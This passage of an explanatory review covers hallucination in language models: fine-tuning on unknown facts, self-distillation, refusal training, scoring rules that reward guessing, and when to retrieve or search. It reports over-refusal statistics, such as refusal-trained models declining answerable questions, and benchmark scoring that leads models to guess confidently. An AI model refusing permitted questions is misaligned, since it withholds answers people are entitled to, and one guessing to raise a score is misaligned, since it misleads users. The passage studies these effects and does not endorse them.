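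The formula predicts the right order at each scale but is less accurate across scales. The identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, compared with 0.71 for the name-like places. If those values are used for ρ, the formula predicts that a million identifiers should do more damage than 10,000 name-like places, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues use the account only to predict orderings, and the overlap that matters may be much smaller than the similarity they measured.

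The experiment is strong evidence against a habit of guessing that spreads equally to all questions. It doesn't rule out a habit limited to questions that resemble the training examples, since that habit would also spread more easily to Milan from "Bergadena" than from a string of random characters.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a change inside the model that fits either explanation. They invented people with four attributes (birth year, death year, degree subject and university) and taught a small Qwen model the facts about some of these people. They then fine-tuned the model on questions in which they had replaced all the known facts about one attribute with unknown ones. Accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half.

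As the share of unknown facts rose, the model attended less to the person's name when it answered, and its errors increased. These errors resemble the unassociated errors that Cheang and colleagues describe, in which little information passes from the subject to the answer. The evidence is correlational, but adding a few known facts near the end of training restored the attention and removed much of the damage.

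Dang and colleagues also found that a few unknown facts did more harm when they were the only training examples of their type than when the training data also included known facts of that type. They conclude that a completely unfamiliar type of fact is especially disruptive. Part of the difference may instead come from the lack of known examples, which give the model practice at recalling that type of fact.

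### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to limit the damage. The first trains only the attention weights and leaves the MLPs unchanged. The second, self-distillation, trains the model on known facts for one pass and saves a copy. It then trains the model on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. The results are for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

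| What the training changes | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 95% | 78% |
| MLP weights only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention weights only | 1% | 93% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary training | 91% |
| All weights, known facts only | None in the training data | 96% |

Training only the attention weights preserves old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, so it suits developers who want to change the style or format of a model's output. Only self-distillation adds new facts while keeping most of the old ones. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, leaving accuracy on known facts at 78% to 84%.

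Both methods also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with sample responses. Accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Self-distillation scored slightly higher than ordinary training on a test of instruction following.

Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models learned new facts by asking the same questions used in training. A model could answer those questions correctly and still fail when they are reworded or reversed. It would then be failing to recall a fact it had learned, rather than making an error from ignorance. Asking about the new facts in other ways would show how usable they are.

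### Training a model to refuse

Developers can also use facts a model doesn't know to teach it when not to answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". At the early peak in performance, the retrained model answered 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Training past that peak no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

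The training prevents some errors better than others, depending on how the model produces them. In their refusal experiment, Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that type, 28% of questions with associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors worked poorly for both types of error.

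Cheang and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the hidden states. For a model to refuse a new question, the question must share some pattern with those it was trained to refuse. The hidden states for unassociated errors form a cluster, so a model can learn to refuse questions whose states fall in it. The hidden states for associated errors are scattered among those for correct answers, so learning to refuse some of these questions does little to help the model recognize others.

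The cluster may partly reflect how obscure the people are, since unassociated errors are most common for little-known people. A model could reach a high refusal rate just by refusing questions about unfamiliar names. Among questions the model can answer correctly, comparing refusal rates for obscure and famous people would show how much of the unnecessary refusal comes from unfamiliar names.

The benefit is still large when unassociated errors are common. If the refusal rates held for all of Llama's original answers and the other answers stayed the same, training on unassociated errors would cut wrong answers by 73%. Unassociated errors would fall from 7,381 to 1,330 and associated errors from 1,406 to 1,010. Right answers would also fall, from 3,506 to about 2,470, but their share of the answers given would rise from 29% to 51%. Associated errors, which are the hardest for detectors to catch,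 would rise from 16% to 43% of all errors.

### Inviting the model to say "I don't know"

A prompt can let a model decline to answer without any training. Kim and colleagues added such an instruction, which cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of errors and hardly changed semantic illusions. Much of this contrast comes from the labelling rules, so it may not show that the option to decline reduces errors only when the model lacks the fact.

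An error stops counting as a confabulation if the model answers "I don't know" even once under the new instruction, but a semantic illusion keeps its label however often the model gives that answer. The model answers each question 50 times under the instruction, across ten paraphrases and five decoding settings. The drop to 4% therefore shows that the model hedges at least once on most of these questions, but it may still give a confident wrong answer most of the time. The share of the 50 replies that decline to answer, reported separately for each type of error, would better measure what a user would see.

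### How scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess at missing facts partly because developers select models with tests that reward guessing. The guessing starts earlier, when a base model learns to imitate text in which people state facts. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the share that appears exactly once in the training text is an estimate of how much the model has never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model whose probabilities match its training text should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

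Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, it scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit. Under one-point scoring, the model that Gekhman and colleagues taught to say "I don't know" got worse, because its right answers fell from 43% to 36%. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores better on average than saying so.

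Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and answering with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

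Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They added a check to four leading models in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. When each wrong answer loses 1 point, a model's score is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, so the published scores show roughly how often each model was right, was wrong or declined.

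| Model | Right / wrong / declined | Right / wrong / declined with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Every model's score improved under scoring that deducts 1 point for each error.

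Even without the check, stating the scoring rule in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. The prompt offered half a point for declining, which creates the same incentive as deducting a point for a wrong answer. But under rules equivalent to deductions of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Models therefore need better estimates of their chance of being right, as well as an incentive to decline when that chance is low.

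The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a remedy that declines more often, but not that training under such a rule would make models hallucinate less. The remedy would probably help most with errors from ignorance, where the model's guesses tend to vary. A confident error on a known fact would often pass the check, because the model would give the same wrong answer twice.

### How often current models decline

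Şenol and colleagues measured how 14 models behave when they are unlikely to know the answer. In August 2026, with search and reasoning switched off, they asked 3,000 questions, divided equally among invented things, events after the model's training, obscure facts and the documents with a missing value. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Declined or hedged | False answer without a hedge | Right answer without a hedge |
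|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 9% |

These rates are not estimates for ordinary use. Half of the questions are impossible for a model to answer correctly, so a model that refused everything would look almost ideal. The automatic labels also showed larger differences between models than human labels did, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 11% and 63%.

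Newer models don't necessarily decline more often. Claude 5 Sonnet gave more right answers than the much older Claude 3 Haiku, but also more false ones. Of the four kinds of question, models had the worst combined score for caution and calibration on those about obscure but real facts. They answered 23.6% of these questions correctly without hedging, so declining all of them would have withheld many correct answers.

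## Deciding which remedy an error needs

Every test that sorts errors by type compares the model's answers with a known right answer, which a system answering real users does not have. Rewording a question 30 times can show that an error is recoverable, but only if someone can recognize the right answer among the replies.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) argues that the fix should match the cause of an error. For example, it recommends retrieval over retraining when a model's information is out of date. A system that works this way has to judge both whether an answer is wrong and whether the model holds the right one. Most available signals help mainly with judging whether the answer is wrong.

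### Signals available without the right answer

A system can ask the model a question several times, or in several wordings, and check whether the answers agree. This check misses errors that the model repeats, such as confident errors on known facts and many associated hallucinations. For these, Pesaranghader and Li recommend also measuring calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. Measuring it can show that a model is overconfident, but it requires known right answers and can't show which answer is wrong.

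Disagreement among a model's answers doesn't reveal whether the model knows the right one. A model will give varied answers if it is guessing among a dozen names, but also if it knows the fact and recalls it under only one in eight wordings of the question. Taking the most common answer may not help when recall is this unreliable, because the right answer is rare.

Classifiers can use hidden states to predict an error before the model answers. Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden state at the last token of the question to predict whether a model would get a question wrong after false sample answers, even though it knew the answer (the Snowballing setting). They report that this worked for all three of their models. Classifiers trained at the end of the answer did worse when applied to the end of the question. For Mistral, those trained on the model's own errors reached 60%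 to 70% accuracy at some layers on TriviaQA but did poorly on Natural Questions. Those trained on generic wrong answers for Mistral did no better than chance.

An early warning would let a system choose a remedy before it generates an answer. But the experiment included only questions whose answers the model knew, so it doesn't show how the classifier would score a question when the model lacks the answer. If the classifier flagged both kinds of question, it would detect errors without showing which remedy they need.

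A subject's familiarity is a better guide to ignorance, but it misses associated errors about famous people. It can also lead to unnecessary searches, because the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested had stored most of the rare facts too. An unfamiliar name is a stronger reason to search when the model is small and has stored much less.

Models can also report their confidence or decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that models use internal confidence to decide whether to abstain from factual questions. The paper does not establish whether they also do this when they reason before answering. A model that is confident in a wrong answer will not abstain, whether or not it has stored the right one.

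Low confidence is also a poor guide to which remedy to use. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026), a model's confidence helped decide whether to go beyond a direct answer, but not which of several more compute-intensive methods would be worth using. Those experiments used reasoning tasks, not questions about single facts.

### Systems that choose at run time

*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) sets out the choice as a comparison of costs:

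- Answering costs the expected loss from the model's own errors.
- Consulting a better source costs a fee plus the expected loss that remains.
- Abstaining costs a fixed penalty.

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, searching a loss of 0.1 and abstaining a loss of 0.35. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, answering has an expected loss of 0.4. If searching would raise that chance to 80%, its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the system should search. If searching would leave the chance at 60%, its expected loss is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the system should abstain. The paper assumes that the better source gives the true probabilities, but a search engine does not.

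Many working systems offer fewer choices. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) asks the model whether it can answer part of a question from what it has gathered so far, then either retrieves more or answers. Its answering prompt forbids uncertain responses, so if the model wrongly decides not to retrieve, it guesses. *To Retrieve or To Think?* (2026) chooses between searching and further thinking by measuring how far the model's reasoning has moved from the material it treats as known. *RASER* (2026) starts with one retrieval, predicts how well each of three retrieval methods would do, and subtracts a penalty for the tokens each would use. These rules depend on confidence or on gaps in the gathered text, and none directly tests whether the fact is in the model's weights.

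Other systems use thinking selectively. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models could access 10% to 20% of facts only through thinking. For the rest, thinking was either unnecessary or not enough, so a system that always uses it wastes much of the computation.

*Large Decision Models* (2026) reports a policy that reduces computation on decision tasks by using reasoning only when the model's two best options are close. The cut-off selected 30% of the validation items. On four of five test sets, the policy did about as well as reasoning on every item, but on the fifth it scored 85.2%, while reasoning on every item scored 92.0%.

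Thinking can also make a model less likely to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared 13 models with thinking on and off, without retrieval. Thinking raised the accuracy of their answers by an average of 1.1 percentage points but lowered their rate of correct abstention by 14 points. Part of this drop came from responses that changed from abstaining to claiming that the question rested on a false premise. A system that uses thinking whenever confidence is low could therefore lose some correct abstentions.

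### Learning when to search

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, trained small models to decide between answering from memory and searching. Their method has four steps:

1. The model practises answering each training question both from memory and with a search engine. It receives a reward whenever its answer matches the listed one.
2. The model answers each question several more times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, the question gets the label "yes", meaning that the model can answer without searching. Otherwise the label is "no".
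3. The model learns to predict the label. It reasons about whether it knows enough, writes "yes" or "no", and receives a reward if it matches the label.
4. In use, the model makes this decision first. After a "yes" it answers from memory, and after a "no" it can search up to three times.

They tested the method on seven datasets, including TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. The table gives averages for two models with 3 billion parameters.

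| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when trained to use memory only | 23.1% | 29.6% |
| Right answers when trained to search, which it almost always did | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Right answers with AdaSearch | 36.0% | 39.0% |
| Questions answerable from memory on which AdaSearch skipped the search | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| Answers from memory that were right when AdaSearch skipped the search | 45.1% | 53.0% |

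AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than the models that searched almost every time, and was about 2 percentage points less accurate. The search count overstates how much computation this saves, because it leaves out the reasoning that the model writes before each decision. The decisions were also unreliable. When the Qwen model chose not to search, its answer was wrong more than half the time (bottom row).

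Lin and colleagues did not evaluate the method by type of error. Their labels record how often a model answers correctly from memory, not whether it has stored the fact. The model answers a typical semantic illusion correctly under far fewer than half of the wordings, so the label would probably be "no". The training would then teach the model to use the search engine for that question, as it does for facts the model never learned.

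### When sorting pays

The external-knowledge methods that Kim and colleagues tested don't distinguish between types of error, since they respond to every type at similar rates. Whether sorting errors by type would work better depends on which errors each remedy corrects and what resources it requires.

Take 100 errors in the proportions that Kim and colleagues found without inviting "I don't know": 62 that some rewording corrects, 36 that none does, and 2 with expressed uncertainty, which can be left aside. Assume that the system knows all these answers are wrong, and that:

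- Rewording costs 1 unit and corrects 30% of the recoverable errors and 4% of the others. These rates are below 100% even for recoverable errors because the system has to pick an answer without knowing which is right.
- Retrieval costs 5 units and corrects 40% of the recoverable errors and 20% of the others.
- A router sends recoverable errors to rewording and the others to retrieval. It costs nothing and is right 70% of the time for each kind.

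The rates roughly follow the results of Kim and colleagues, except for the 40% and the costs, which are illustrative.

| Policy | Errors sent to retrieval | Errors corrected | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording for all | 0 | 20.0 | 98 |
| Retrieval for all | 98 | 32.0 | 490 |
| Router that is right 70% of the time | 43.8 | 25.9 | 273 |
| Perfect router | 36 | 25.8 | 242 |

The perfect router corrects no more errors than the imperfect one, because retrieval works better on both kinds of error, so a recoverable error sent there by mistake is more likely to be corrected. Sorting can therefore only save money, and the saving is modest. Sending the same number of errors to retrieval at random would correct 25.4 errors, half an error fewer than the 70% router.

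Retrieval uses 4 more units than rewording. For an unrecoverable error, it yields 0.16 more corrections, or one per 25 extra units. For a recoverable error, it yields 0.10 more, or one per 40. Perfect sorting is therefore the best policy only if a correction is worth between 25 and 40 units. Below that range, the system should reword everything, and above it, the system should retrieve for everything. For the 70% router, the range shrinks to about 30 to 36 units.

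Sorting is more useful when retrieval is worse than rewording at correcting recoverable errors. If retrieval corrected only 20% of each kind of error, using it for every error would correct 19.6 of them, rewording every error would correct 20.0, and the 70% router would correct 22.2. Any router that was right more than 52% of the time would correct more errors than either remedy alone. But the 70% router would use 175 more units than rewording everything, or about 81 for each extra correction.

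### Searching every time

If searching takes few resources and helps with both kinds of error, a router's mistakes may outweigh the benefit of skipping some searches. Lin and colleagues' results give this some support, because the models that searched almost every time were the most accurate. When they raised the cut-off for a "yes" label above one-half, AdaSearch searched more often and became more accurate, even though its score for deciding when to search fell.

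Searching has drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure. Lin and colleagues point out that it can expose a model to malicious pages and leak private information. It also takes time, though how much varies. In *Retrieval as a Decision*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2025) found that retrieving for every PopQA question added 3.8 seconds to a Qwen model's average of 2.1 seconds, but only 1.3 seconds to Llama-3.1-8B's average of 10.3 seconds.

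Retrieval also made both models less accurate. Llama's score fell from 80.8% to 67.6% on TriviaQA and from 35.2% to 24.8% on PopQA. Wang and colleagues blame passages that look relevant but distract the model. In their method, the model first drafts 20 tokens without retrieval, then retrieves passages only if the average gap between the top two candidates for each token is small.

With this rule, Llama scored 83.8% on TriviaQA while retrieving for only 0.1% of questions. Retrieving that rarely can change accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so nearly all of the 3-point gain over never retrieving must have another cause. The 13-point loss from always retrieving is much larger than this unexplained difference.

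The quality of the search probably explains part of the loss. The smaller Llama model that Lin and colleagues used scored 35.7% on PopQA with basic retrieval and no extra training, well above the larger model's 24.8%. The two studies may have used different questions and scoring, but Wang and colleagues also indexed only part of Wikipedia, so some relevant passages may have been missing.

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) measures the harm from retrieval directly, as the share of answers right from memory that become wrong after retrieval. Wang and colleagues' results imply that this share was at least 16% for Llama on TriviaQA (13.2/80.8) and 30% on PopQA.

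The example with 100 errors leaves out this harm because it includes no right answers. If those errors came from a set of 300 questions, using retrieval on every question would also affect the 200 right answers. At a rate of 16%, 32 of those would become errors, canceling the 32 corrections. A system that could tell which answers were wrong would avoid this loss, even if it used retrieval on every error without sorting them by type.
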